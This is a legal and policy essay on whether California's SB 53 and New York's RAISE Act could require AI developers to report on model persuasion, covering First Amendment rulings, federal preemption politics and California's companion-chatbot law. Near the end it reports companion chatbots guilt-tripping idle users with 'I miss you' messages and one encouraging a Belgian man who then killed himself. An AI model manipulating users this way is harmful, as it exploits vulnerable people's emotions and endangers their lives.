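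Like SB 53, AB 587 set no standard. A platform with no policy on misinformation could report that it had none. The trial judge, William Shubb, thought that made the reports factual. He applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law, though he admitted that the reports did not easily fit the usual definition of commercial speech.

The Ninth Circuit reversed him on September 4, 2024. Judge Milan Smith, writing for a unanimous panel, found few signs of commercial speech in the reports, since they advertised nothing and a company had no economic reason of its own to write them. He said a platform's existing terms might be commercial speech, but its opinions about those terms were different. In his view, a company that defines hate speech is taking a side. He gave the examples of a post quoting slogans from a campus protest and of posts about election fraud, which one company might call misinformation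 and another might not.

California argued that AB 587 was only a transparency measure. Smith asked "transparency into what?" and imagined a law that makes a platform disclose its managers' political affiliations. Those affiliations would be plain facts about the business that some customers would want to know, yet nobody would call the disclosure commercial speech. He reasoned that if information counted as commercial whenever it might affect a customer's choice, a state could make a company disclose almost any political fact and face only a lenient test.

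The panel applied strict scrutiny and found the reports broader than the state needed. It reasoned that customers would still learn something useful if a company disclosed whether it moderated a category without defining it. The state had not argued that the law could survive strict scrutiny, so the panel decided this point without opposing argument.

The panel also contrasted AB 587 with Texas and Florida laws that required platforms to describe their moderation practices or publish general statistics without asking about named controversial subjects. It declined to decide whether AB 587's similar provisions were valid. So the ruling does not prohibit all reporting requirements. A requirement seems most open to challenge when the state picks a politically disputed subject and makes a company give its opinion on it.

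California gave up the rest of the fight. Courthouse News' *X Corp., California reach agreement in free speech case* (2025) reports that the state conceded the First Amendment violation in a settlement that February. A final judgment in March permanently bars it from enforcing the provisions on content categories, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *X'ed Out*, a law firm's note. The law professor Eric Goldman calls what is left of AB 587 "a smoldering wreck" and doubts that the state will want to enforce it. (Goldman, in *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*, treats the whole law as an attempt at censorship.)

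### NetChoice and the reports on harm to children

Three weeks before the X ruling, the same three judges had decided a case closer to SB 53, because the reports at issue were about risk. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which the legislature passed unanimously in 2022, applies to online businesses whose services children are likely to use. Before offering a new service, a business had to assess eight factors, including whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful" content. It had to document any risk it found and make a timed plan to reduce or remove that risk before children used the service. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued.

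In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), a Ninth Circuit panel gave two reasons why the First Amendment applied to a duty to report on risks to children. First, the duty compelled speech by making companies "opine on potential harm to children". California pointed out that the reports were confidential, but the judges answered that the First Amendment can protect a speaker even when only the government will read the words. Second, the duty "deputizes" companies as censors for the state. To judge whether children might see harmful material, a company has to decide what is harmful, and it then has to do something about it. In California's own example, a pupil researches eating disorders for school and is then shown more articles on the subject, and the company would have to decide whether those articles would hurt her.

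National Law Review reports that the court held the requirement subject to strict scrutiny and facially unconstitutional, meaning invalid in general and not only for one company. It also reports that 18 of 20 state consumer privacy laws require similar assessments for some uses of personal data. Those assessments mostly cover data and security, which gives the laws a better chance of being upheld, but they show how much ordinary regulation now consists of making companies write down risks.

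When the case returned to the same judges, they lifted most of a second injunction on March 12, 2026, because NetChoice had not shown everything the rest of the Act covers. Judge Smith reminded the association that such challengers "must clear a high bar". The rule on risk reports was not part of this appeal and "remains enjoined", according to the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). That rule had been easier to attack because it raised the same First Amendment question for every business.

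### xAI and the training-data law

A third California law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), requires developers of generative AI to publish something much drier, a summary of the data they trained on. According to Lawfare, the summary covers where the data came from, roughly how much there is, how it serves the system's purpose, and whether it includes copyrighted, personal or synthetic material. Newsom signed the law in September 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, the same day as SB 53.

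Elon Musk's company xAI sued over AB 2013 in late December 2025, arguing that the law violated its right to free speech and would force it to reveal trade secrets, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). Federal judge Jesus Bernal of the Central District of California denied a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. He accepted that xAI had a real fear of enforcement and could sue, but he found its claim that the state was taking its property too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

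Bernal objected largely to xAI's lack of proof. He criticised its "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about how the industry develops models, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He still thought xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), though an injunction requires likely success. The order therefore leaves California's law in force for now but sets very little precedent, and a better-documented challenge could succeed.

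xAI appealed, and California asked the Ninth Circuit to affirm because the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Lawyers use that phrase for intermediate scrutiny, which may mean that the state doesn't want to stake everything on *Zauderer*. On July 22, 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute filed a brief on California's side. It urged a relaxed standard for laws that bring out accurate information about commercial products, as Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) explains. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed the same day with 28 scholars and civil society groups, also supports the state. The parties were still briefing the appeal that summer.

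Free-speech specialists disagree about laws like these. Goldman sees compelled transparency about editorial decisions as a route to censorship. The Knight Institute, which exists to defend the First Amendment, worries more that AI companies decide what the public may know about their systems. Both could be right about different laws, because reporting a fact such as the size of a dataset is different from taking a position on what counts as misinformation.

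### A persuasion clause for SB 53

If California added "influencing the beliefs or votes of large numbers of people" to SB 53's list as a fourth kind of conduct, that change alone would do almost nothing, because the law's thresholds for casualties and property damage would still apply. A developer might have to report on the risk that such influence causes riots, but could ignore its effect on elections.

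To reach the election campaign described earlier, the legislature would also have to make the influence itself count as the harm, whether or not anyone died. Assume that it does, and leaves the rest of SB 53 alone. A large developer about to release a model would then have to do the following:

- In its frontier AI framework, describe the threshold at which a model's influence becomes a catastrophic risk, and how it tests for that. It might write that a ten-minute conversation must not move the average voter by more than ten points on a hundred-point scale.
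- Describe what it does when a model passes the threshold. It might make the model refuse to tailor political messages to a voter's personality, or decide to do nothing and say so.
- Describe its use of outside testers, and the internal rules that make its staff follow the framework.
- At release, publish a summary of its tests and their results, and say how far outsiders took part.
- Every three months or so, send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the same risk from the company's own use of its models.
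- Within 15 days of discovering it, report any case in which the risk came true.

The developer could redact trade secrets and material whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it would have to explain each redaction as far as it safely could. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection does not list political embarrassment as a ground for redaction. If the developer later raised its ten-point limit to fifteen, it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

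Two of these duties would look odd if they applied to persuading voters. The report on internal use would cover a company that used its own model to campaign against a ballot measure on AI, so the company might have to tell the state how powerful its own political advocacy is. The incident report would require a company to tell a state agency that its model had changed an election, and the officials reading the report might include some who won that election.

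SB 53's rule against materially false statements would also apply. An elected attorney general could sue a developer for understating its model's influence on voters. The developer could defend itself by showing that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but it would have to do so during a political dispute.

### Which test would apply

California would argue that *Zauderer* applies because the report is a statement about a product, like a car's fuel economy. Whether a test moved people's opinions by eight points is a factual question, and the Berkeley phone case shows that an accurate figure can be uncontroversial even when people disagree about the subject. The state would add that developers have an economic motive to publish such documents. Anthropic told the Assembly committee that it already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, and that other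 leading companies did something similar. Business customers read those reports before they buy.

The state would also try to distinguish its law from the two it lost in court. One made X reveal its opinions of other people's posts, whereas a developer would be measuring a model it built. The other, the children's code, ordered companies to reduce the risks they found. SB 53 does not, and committee staff described it as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they reduce risks. A developer could lawfully publish a framework with no safeguards against persuasion if it honestly disclosed that it had none.

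The developer has good answers to most of this. Its report would not be an advertisement or propose a sale. The state's point about economic motive supports treating what companies choose to publish as commercial speech, but a reporting duty matters only when a company would rather have kept quiet. The fuel-economy comparison fits the test results but not the threshold, because no experiment can establish how much influence over voters is too much. A company expresses a view about democracy whether it sets the limit at ten points or sets no limit. In the X case, the judges counted even a refusal to define a category as a kind of disclosure, because users would criticise the platform for moderating too little.

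The wording of the clause adds to the problem because it does not mention lies. A model that persuaded ten million people to get a flu vaccine would have influenced the beliefs of large numbers of people, and so would one that taught them history. To decide which influence to report, the developer would have to sort good persuasion from bad, which is nearly what the Ninth Circuit refused to let California require about harm to children.

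The two sides are closer on censorship. SB 53 doesn't order developers to weaken their models' political arguments, but it does require them to follow any safeguard they publish. The easiest safeguard to promise is a model that declines to discuss politics persuasively. If a company promised that, users would get duller answers about candidates and taxes because of a law that officially only requires reporting. In the X case, the Ninth Circuit took this kind of indirect pressure into account but refused to consider whether officials had intended it.

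*Zauderer* therefore probably would not apply to the clause as worded. The court would most likely find that the clause compels opinions about politics and apply strict scrutiny. A panel might instead apply intermediate scrutiny if it gave more weight to the test results than to the threshold, or if it followed the Knight Institute's argument in the xAI appeal.

### Who would win

California would win easily under *Zauderer*, since its interest in honest elections is substantial and the companies already know how to run such tests. It would also have a fair chance under intermediate scrutiny if it presented experimental evidence in court and not just general worries about technology.

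A reporting law would have a harder time under strict scrutiny, but it could survive. The state could cite Mendez's deepfake order both on the compelling interest and on the need to try milder methods before a ban. California never argued in the X case that its law could survive strict scrutiny, so a state that did would be making a new argument. It would have to define its purpose carefully. AB 587's stated aim was to help consumers choose a platform, which is a modest reason to make a company explain its politics. Warning election officials about a new means of mass manipulation is a stronger reason.

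The developer would reply that the state could learn most of this itself. Anyone can recruit volunteers and measure how much a released chatbot changes their views. University researchers already do this without compelling anyone to speak, and the state could fund such studies. This argument fails for unreleased models and a company's internal use of them, but the report on internal use comes closest to monitoring the company's own political speech. The developer could also argue that the state needs only the measured amount of influence, not the developer's opinion of how much is dangerous.

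The developer would probably win in the Ninth Circuit, especially on the threshold and the internal-use report. Because the clause would require every large developer to answer the same political question, the judges would probably allow a general challenge to it, as they did in both 2024 cases.

California could reduce the legal risk by requiring developers to publish the results of one standard experiment that tests every model on the same issues, with arguments on both sides of each. Developers would not have to set a threshold, describe safeguards or call the result dangerous. The results would resemble the general statistics that the judges distinguished from AB 587's reports. A challenger would still argue that the figure is not commercial speech and that the state chose the subject because it dislikes persuasion. The state's chances might be close to even, and the xAI appeal may make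 the outcome easier to predict.

A redrafted clause of this kind would fit better in a consumer-information law than in SB 53, which relies on each developer to set its own thresholds. Wiener's light-touch design made the bill easier to pass, but it would also do the most to expose a persuasion item to a free speech challenge. The state avoids setting a standard by letting companies define the danger, and this forces them to give an opinion.

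### The same duty for biological weapons

SB 53 already imposes these duties for biological weapons, and much of the developer's argument applies there too. A report on whether a model could help someone make a pathogen is not an advertisement either. The developer must use judgement to set a threshold and must in effect "opine" on potential harm. If the Ninth Circuit applied its definition of commercial speech mechanically, the existing law would also face strict scrutiny.

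| | Biological weapons | Beliefs and votes |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must judge | Whether the model gives expert-level help to an attacker | How much influence over the public is too much |
| Is the outcome itself disputed? | Hardly at all | Yes, by whichever side gains from it |
| Likely safeguard | Refusing instructions for making a pathogen | Refusing or weakening political arguments |
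| Could the state test for itself? | Only with scarce expertise, and with some danger | Fairly easily, once a model is public |
| Probable winner under SB 53's present design | The state | The developer |

The state would have several ways to defend the weapons report. Thomas's remark in *NIFLA* about long-accepted health and safety warnings seems to fit a document about mass poisoning, though not obviously one about elections. *Zauderer* might apply, because even developers who disagree about how dangerous their models are agree that an epidemic is bad. If strict scrutiny applied, preventing mass death would be about as compelling an interest as a state can have. The state could instead ban risky models, which restricts more speech, or wait for an attack, but both are worse than requiring a report.

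A developer could still challenge a duty to report on bioweapons on free speech grounds. Safeguarding against weapons also means refusing to provide information, so the developer could object that the state was recruiting it to censor scientific facts. A court would probably be reluctant to strike down the duty for that reason, but the argument isn't frivolous, and a company with detailed evidence of the burden would have a stronger case than xAI has presented so far.

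Reports on either subject are compelled speech, so the two differ mostly in how politically controversial they are and how strong the state's interest is. By September 2025 the legislature knew, or could easily have known, that the Ninth Circuit had blocked the reports California required on harm to children and on disinformation. It still passed a bill that made companies assess and report risks, accepting some constitutional risk in order to cover weapons and cyberattacks.

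### The risk to the rest of the law

A drafter who cared more about weapons than persuasion might worry that if a court struck down a clause on persuasion, the rest of SB 53 would be struck down too. California's courts normally keep the valid parts of a law when they strike down another part, particularly if the legislature has written a clause asking them to, and AB 587's terms-of-service rule outlived its reports on content. The children's code was more worrying. Its risk reports were tied to a provision that let companies correct a violation before the state could sue. A trial judge twice blocked the whole Act, the second time partly because she thought the legislature would not have wanted the rest of it without that provision. The Ninth Circuit did not undo her second order until March 2026, so the whole Act was blocked in the summer of 2025.

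A persuasion item in SB 53 would be easier to remove, because a judge could delete that one entry from the list and leave the other three readable. The greater drawback of including it might have been an early lawsuit with a sympathetic argument about political speech. Without that item, companies have a rather unattractive case to bring, since a developer that sues over bioweapon reports has to explain to the public why it doesn't want to write them.

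### New York

The Ninth Circuit's rulings do not bind federal courts in New York, which follow the Second Circuit. The Second Circuit has been lenient toward laws that require factual disclosure. In *New York State Restaurant Association v. New York City Board of Health* (2009), it applied *Zauderer* and upheld a rule that made chain restaurants print calorie counts on their menus, though the restaurants objected to the emphasis on calories. New York could argue that a persuasion score, like a calorie count, is a factual disclosure.

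The comparison would work better for a standard test than for a company's own framework, and a ruling on social media weighs against it. In *Volokh v. James*, a federal trial judge applied strict scrutiny to a New York law that made social media networks publish a policy on hateful posts. That case was on appeal to the Second Circuit when the X ruling came out, according to Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*. New York's legislators therefore had a warning from a federal court in their own state before they passed either version of the RAISE Act.

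The amended Act would also give a challenger slightly more to attack, because it requires more detailed frameworks than SB 53 does. The extra detail is mainly a burden and a security problem in a chapter on biological weapons, but in a chapter on voters' beliefs, developers would have to write more political opinion that satisfies a state official.

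## The censorship objection in US politics

A legislator who proposes regulating persuasion risks accusations of censorship as well as a court challenge. Many Republicans believe that officials have used concern about misinformation to suppress lawful speech, and since January 2025 people who hold this view have run the federal government and written its AI policy. Worry about their reaction might have led state legislators to leave persuasion out of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, even where a court would have allowed them to regulate it.

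### From platforms to models

The objection began with social media. On May 1, 2024, the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee published a staff report called *The Censorship-Industrial Complex*. According to the committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024), officials in President Biden's White House spent months pressing Facebook, Google and Amazon to censor books, videos and posts. The committee claims that Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their moderation rules in response by the end of 2021. In a memo, the House Republican Policy Committee also said that the surgeon general tried to remove "true information about side effects".

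On this account, the government can censor speech without passing a law. An official calls a category of speech dangerous, and companies that depend on the government's goodwill remove more than anyone formally ordered. Some of what they remove is true and some is opinion, much of it conservative. Without a statute, people whose posts are removed have little to challenge in court.

Trump made this account official policy on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In the executive order *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship* (Federal Register, 2025), he accused the Biden administration of using the fight against "misinformation" to advance its "preferred narrative about significant matters of public debate". He barred federal employees from helping to unconstitutionally abridge Americans' speech and told the attorney general to investigate the federal government's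 conduct over the previous four years. The order does not mention AI and does not bind states.

The Senate Commerce Committee applied the censorship objection to AI in a document about the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Congress created CISA with bipartisan support to protect national security, and in the committee's view the Biden administration turned it into a censor of social media. The committee warns that "anti-free speech bureaucrats are now setting their sights on" AI, and asks members of Congress to remember CISA when they consider new AI agencies.

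This objection is about how an office's scope could expand, so it applies even to a law that lists only weapons and cyberattacks. An office that starts by collecting reports on pathogens could later ask for reports on misinformation. The concern applies more to New York's new office than to California's, because New York's may consider extra reporting requirements.

AI models also make the worry about censorship harder to dismiss. When a platform deletes a post, its author usually notices and can complain, but when a developer trains a model to avoid an argument, no author can complain and readers may never learn that the argument existed. The federal appeals court for California accepted a related point in the children's code case when it held that a duty to assess harmful content turned companies into censors for the state.

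### Replies to the objection

The first reply is that Republicans have not proved coercion in court. The House Republican Policy Committee's memo concedes that the Supreme Court "declined to take action" against the Biden administration in 2024. The majority in that case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, held that the challengers lacked standing to sue, in part because platforms had their own reasons for moderating posts. The Court did not decide whether officials had violated the First Amendment, so neither side can fairly claim vindication.

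Supporters of AI rules also describe them as protection for consumers and voters. The sponsor of Montana's deepfake law defended it by saying that it only required disclosure. Some Republicans agree with this general approach. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, argued at a conference in December 2026 that states should keep their authority over deepfakes, fraud and children's online safety (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

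This reply works best for forged recordings and scams, which deceive the victim about a fact. It works less well for persuasion in general, because a voter who changes her mind after talking to a chatbot may not be a victim. Supporters of a reporting law can answer more simply that a report by itself removes no speech.

Others think the campaign against censorship itself threatens speech. Legal and political experts worried that the January order showed a willingness to punish civil servants and researchers who study how propaganda spreads, according to WBHM's *A White House order claims to end ‘censorship.’ What does that mean?* Such researchers are also among the people best placed to measure how well AI models persuade.

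Civil-liberties groups outside the conservative movement share part of the objection. The American Civil Liberties Union represented the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The NRA accused Maria Vullo, the former head of New York's Department of Financial Services, of pressing banks and insurers to stop doing business with it because of its advocacy. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that, if the accusations were true, she had violated the First Amendment. The RAISE Act's new office is part of the same department, so a company that felt pressured by the office over political content could cite the case as precedent.

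On AI, the ACLU has been more concerned about discrimination, particularly in police use of facial recognition, than about free speech. But in a statement on a House task force's report, it also noted the "complex considerations around deepfakes, open AI systems, and free speech" and the report's call for narrow laws against concrete harms. The censorship objection applies whichever party's speech suffers, so anyone who holds it should be as suspicious of a federal demand for "objective" models as of a state demand for truthful ones.

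### Federal AI policy in 2025

On June 3, 2025, according to MeriTalk, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute, which evaluates advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", which brought the word "censorship" into federal AI safety policy. He gave no example of the institute suppressing speech.

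The department told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These examples are close to the first part of the list in SB 53. The words "such as" leave room for other risks, and persuasion is arguably demonstrable, since researchers can measure it in experiments. But an agency whose head has just denounced censorship is unlikely to start with persuasion. The practical change may have been modest, though, since FedScoop judged CAISI's primary role to be "more or less the same".

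Seven weeks later, the White House published its AI Action Plan. In a section on free speech, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), it recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) remove references to misinformation from its AI Risk Management Framework, along with those to climate change and to diversity, equity and inclusion. The framework is voluntary guidance that many companies use to organise their work on AI risk.

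*Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that NIST's framework does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation, so the instruction had little to remove. The White House may have had in mind a 2024 companion document on generative AI, in which NIST did cover them. The instruction could matter slightly in California, because SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards into their frameworks. But those frameworks concern only catastrophic risk, so a NIST chapter on misinformation would not have made them cover persuasion.

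The administration does worry about models that influence opinion. In the Action Plan, it recommended that agencies buy models only from developers who keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and Trump signed an order on "woke AI" the same day. The administration also told CAISI to check Chinese models for agreement with the Communist Party's talking points. Lutnick's plan for CAISI included studying "malign foreign influence" through adversaries' AI systems.

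Conservatives and liberals therefore both fear that AI could shift what millions of people believe, but they disagree about who would cause the shift. A persuasion item that covered every political direction could appeal to both, but in 2025 a Democratic state that proposed one would have struggled to convince Washington that the item was neutral.

### The order against state AI laws

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, ten weeks after Newsom signed SB 53 and eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called for a single, "minimally burdensome" national standard under which "censorship is prevented". Trump objected that 50 sets of state rules slow companies down and that some force developers to "embed ideological bias within models". The only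 state law he named was Colorado's, which covered discrimination by AI systems.

The order uses several kinds of pressure:

- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The secretary of commerce must publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states on it lose some of their federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
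- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs".

The secretary's review must at least identify laws that make models alter truthful outputs, and laws that may compel companies to "disclose or report information in a manner that would violate the First Amendment". A law that violates the First Amendment is already unconstitutional, so the second category puts no new limit on states. But it gives federal lawyers a reason to look for cases, and it concerns disclosure and reporting duties, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on.

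Covering persuasion would have made both laws easier to attack. If a company's published safeguards kept its model from making effective political arguments, federal lawyers could argue that the state had compelled the company to alter truthful outputs as well as to produce a report.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave out persuasion but are still open to federal challenge. Trump told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, data centres or governments' own use of AI, but he made no such exception for laws on catastrophic risk. The law firm Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* lists both acts among the laws the order might affect. LawAI notes that the task force can use any legal theory the Justice Department comes up with.

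Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force in January 2026. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that politicians from both parties had objected to the order. On February 19, two Republican members of Congress, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, asked the Commerce Department to put the RAISE Act and Colorado's law on its list, according to S&P Global (2026). They considered the RAISE Act onerous even though it had no item on persuasion.

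### Congress and the preemption fight

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil-liberties group, has made that argument against each of the administration's attempts to override state AI laws. The White House published a legislative framework on March 20, 2026. On July 1 the FTC voted to seek comment on a statement that laws like Colorado's are preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. None of the administration's measures is a statute, so the most secure way to establish a national rule is through Congress.

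On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed a narrower approach in June 2026. Their draft would have made large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks while barring states from regulating model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the three-year ban on state regulation.

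In July, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same computing threshold as SB 53. It would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Under the bill, California could no longer add persuasion to SB 53's reporting duties. The state could still regulate the election campaign described earlier, because the bill preserves state rules for the people and companies that use AI.

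Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would make the bill a minimum standard, overriding weaker state laws but not stricter ones. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

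A federal floor would let a state require reports on persuasion if those reports counted as "more protective" than the federal rule. A developer could argue that a rule discouraging political arguments protects nobody. The outline does not make clear who would settle such a dispute, and Trahan has not released the full text.

Trahan wants to add broader incident reporting and new duties on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, according to Politico reporting that Lau and colleagues summarise. The changes they describe don't include persuasion, even though her party is about to control both houses. That weakens the idea that Republican pressure is the main reason such lists omit persuasion, though she still needs Trump's signature.

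At the December conference, Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, asked for a consistent national approach. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

### Whether the objection reached the state drafters

The committee analyses of SB 53 do not mention censorship, so the case for political influence rests on votes, incentives and the order of events.

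| Date | Federal politics | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| May 2024 | House Judiciary Committee publishes its report on platforms | |
| January 2025 | Trump signs the order on censorship | |
| June 2025 | Lutnick renames the AI Safety Institute | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| July 1, 2025 | Senate rejects the ten-year moratorium | |
| July 8, 2025 | | Wiener puts the list into SB 53 |
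| July 23, 2025 | White House publishes the AI Action Plan | |
| September 2025 | | SB 53 passes and Newsom signs it |
| December 2025 | Trump signs the order against state AI laws | Hochul signs the RAISE Act |
| March 2026 | White House publishes its legislative framework | Hochul signs the amended RAISE Act |

The censorship argument is older than SB 1047. In 2023, the House passed a bill to stop federal employees from pressing companies to censor speech. Wiener and his sponsors could therefore have had the argument in mind from the start, but it had little force in the California legislature.

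Democrats hold large majorities in both states' legislatures, and both governors are Democrats. Wiener could pass SB 53 without any Republican votes. California's legislature had also already risked free-speech fights over deepfakes and employers' political meetings. The fear of losing Republican votes therefore cannot explain much about why SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave out persuasion.

The Senate's early 37 to 0 vote for SB 53 is almost no evidence that Wiener kept Republican support by avoiding persuasion, a subject Republicans associate with censorship. The Senate held that vote before the bill went to the Assembly, where Wiener added the list of risks. Eight senators voted against the final text. Wiener may still have wanted support from both parties for its own sake, or worried about moderate Democrats.

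The threat of federal preemption is a better explanation for the omission of persuasion, because the proposed moratorium was still before Congress when New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. But the moratorium would have applied to state AI laws generally, so leaving out persuasion would not have protected a bill from it. The Senate had rejected the moratorium by the time Wiener added his list on July 8. The Action Plan then advised agencies to limit AI funding for states with burdensome rules, two weeks before the last month of work on SB 53. The September amendments narrowed the bill, but they followed complaints that business groups had made in early July, before the plan came out.

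Utah offers a test of whether a state can avoid federal opposition by leaving persuasion out of its bill. Fiefia's HB 286 used the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53, required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and included a child-protection rule for chatbots. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it and plans to bring it back.

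The letter shows that federal pressure can stop a Republican's bill in a Republican state. It also shows that the White House objected to a bill of this kind that did not cover persuasion in general. A New York or California drafter who left persuasion out to placate Washington would have gained very little.

Federal politics may have had a more indirect effect on New York. Trump's first complaint about state laws was that they differ, and companies had been making the same complaint. Hochul could answer it by adopting California's definition of catastrophic risk, which left persuasion out. Once two large states share a definition, neither can add a risk without giving up that uniformity. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but companies wanted a single definition regardless of federal politics.

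A lawsuit can change a law before any judge rules, as happened in Colorado. On April 9, 2026, xAI sued to block the state's law on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that the law forced it to change its Grok model's output to match the state's view of fairness and that the law's disclosure rules compelled speech. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The department relied on equal protection and left the First Amendment arguments to xAI. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on consumer notices. EPIC said the new law removed many safety and testing requirements.

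Adding persuasion to either list would have invited the same argument that a state was imposing its views on a model. But Colorado retreated after both California and New York had settled their lists, so its retreat can only deter later drafters. In 2025, the relevant threat came from private challengers such as X, NetChoice and Christopher Kohls, who had been winning cases without federal help.

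Developers may also have their own reasons for caution. A company that promised to stop its model from spreading political falsehoods would have to decide which claims are false, and it might then appear to have the "ideological bias" that federal buyers are supposed to avoid under the Action Plan. Critics could also quote from any chapter on persuasion it published. A company with federal contracts therefore has a commercial reason to prefer a law that doesn't require one.

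It is harder to show that this caution shaped the list. OpenAI began tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, in December 2023, so SB 1047 left out a danger that a leading developer was tracking at the time. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, while SB 53 was before the Senate, and said it would handle the danger through other measures, including its ban on using its tools for political campaigning. The removal may have made the gap in SB 53 look more normal by July 2025, but Wiener's list had already left persuasion out.

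## US laws that do name manipulation

New York, Texas and California each passed a law addressing AI manipulation in 2025, and in 2026 California and New York added stricter ones for children. Fear of lawsuits or of being accused of censorship therefore did not keep American legislators away from the subject altogether. California and New York left persuasion out of their frontier laws, but they were willing to regulate some of what chatbots tell people.

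None of these laws covers manipulation in general, though. Of the three from 2025, only Texas's uses the word, in a section heading. Committee staff and state officials in California and New York spoke of manipulation, but the laws there set rules about notices, suicide and flattery.

### Notices and suicide protocols

Newsom signed Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) on October 13, 2025, two weeks after SB 53. It covers companion chatbots, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), a staff analysis for the Assembly, says the bill addresses the "emotional manipulation risks" of such chatbots. It describes chatbots that send idle users messages such as "I miss you" to guilt them into returning, and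 a Belgian man who killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to "join" it in paradise.

A company that offers a companion chatbot in California must do the following:

- Tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person might think otherwise.
- Keep and publish a protocol for preventing output that promotes suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. Without a protocol, the chatbot may not engage with users at all.
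- Remind users it knows are minors, every three hours by default, to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against the chatbot telling minors to have sex.
- From July 2027, report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on its protocols and on how often it referred users for help.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The suicide protocol and the first notice protect adults as well as children.

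Legislators weakened SB 243 on September 4, 2025, the day before SB 53's list reached its final form, by replacing outside audits with self-reporting and dropping the three-hour reminders for adults. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, then withdrew its support. In the passages staff quoted, the trade groups that still opposed the bill objected to its broad definition of a companion chatbot and to private lawsuits. As with SB 53, none of the quoted objections concerned free speech.

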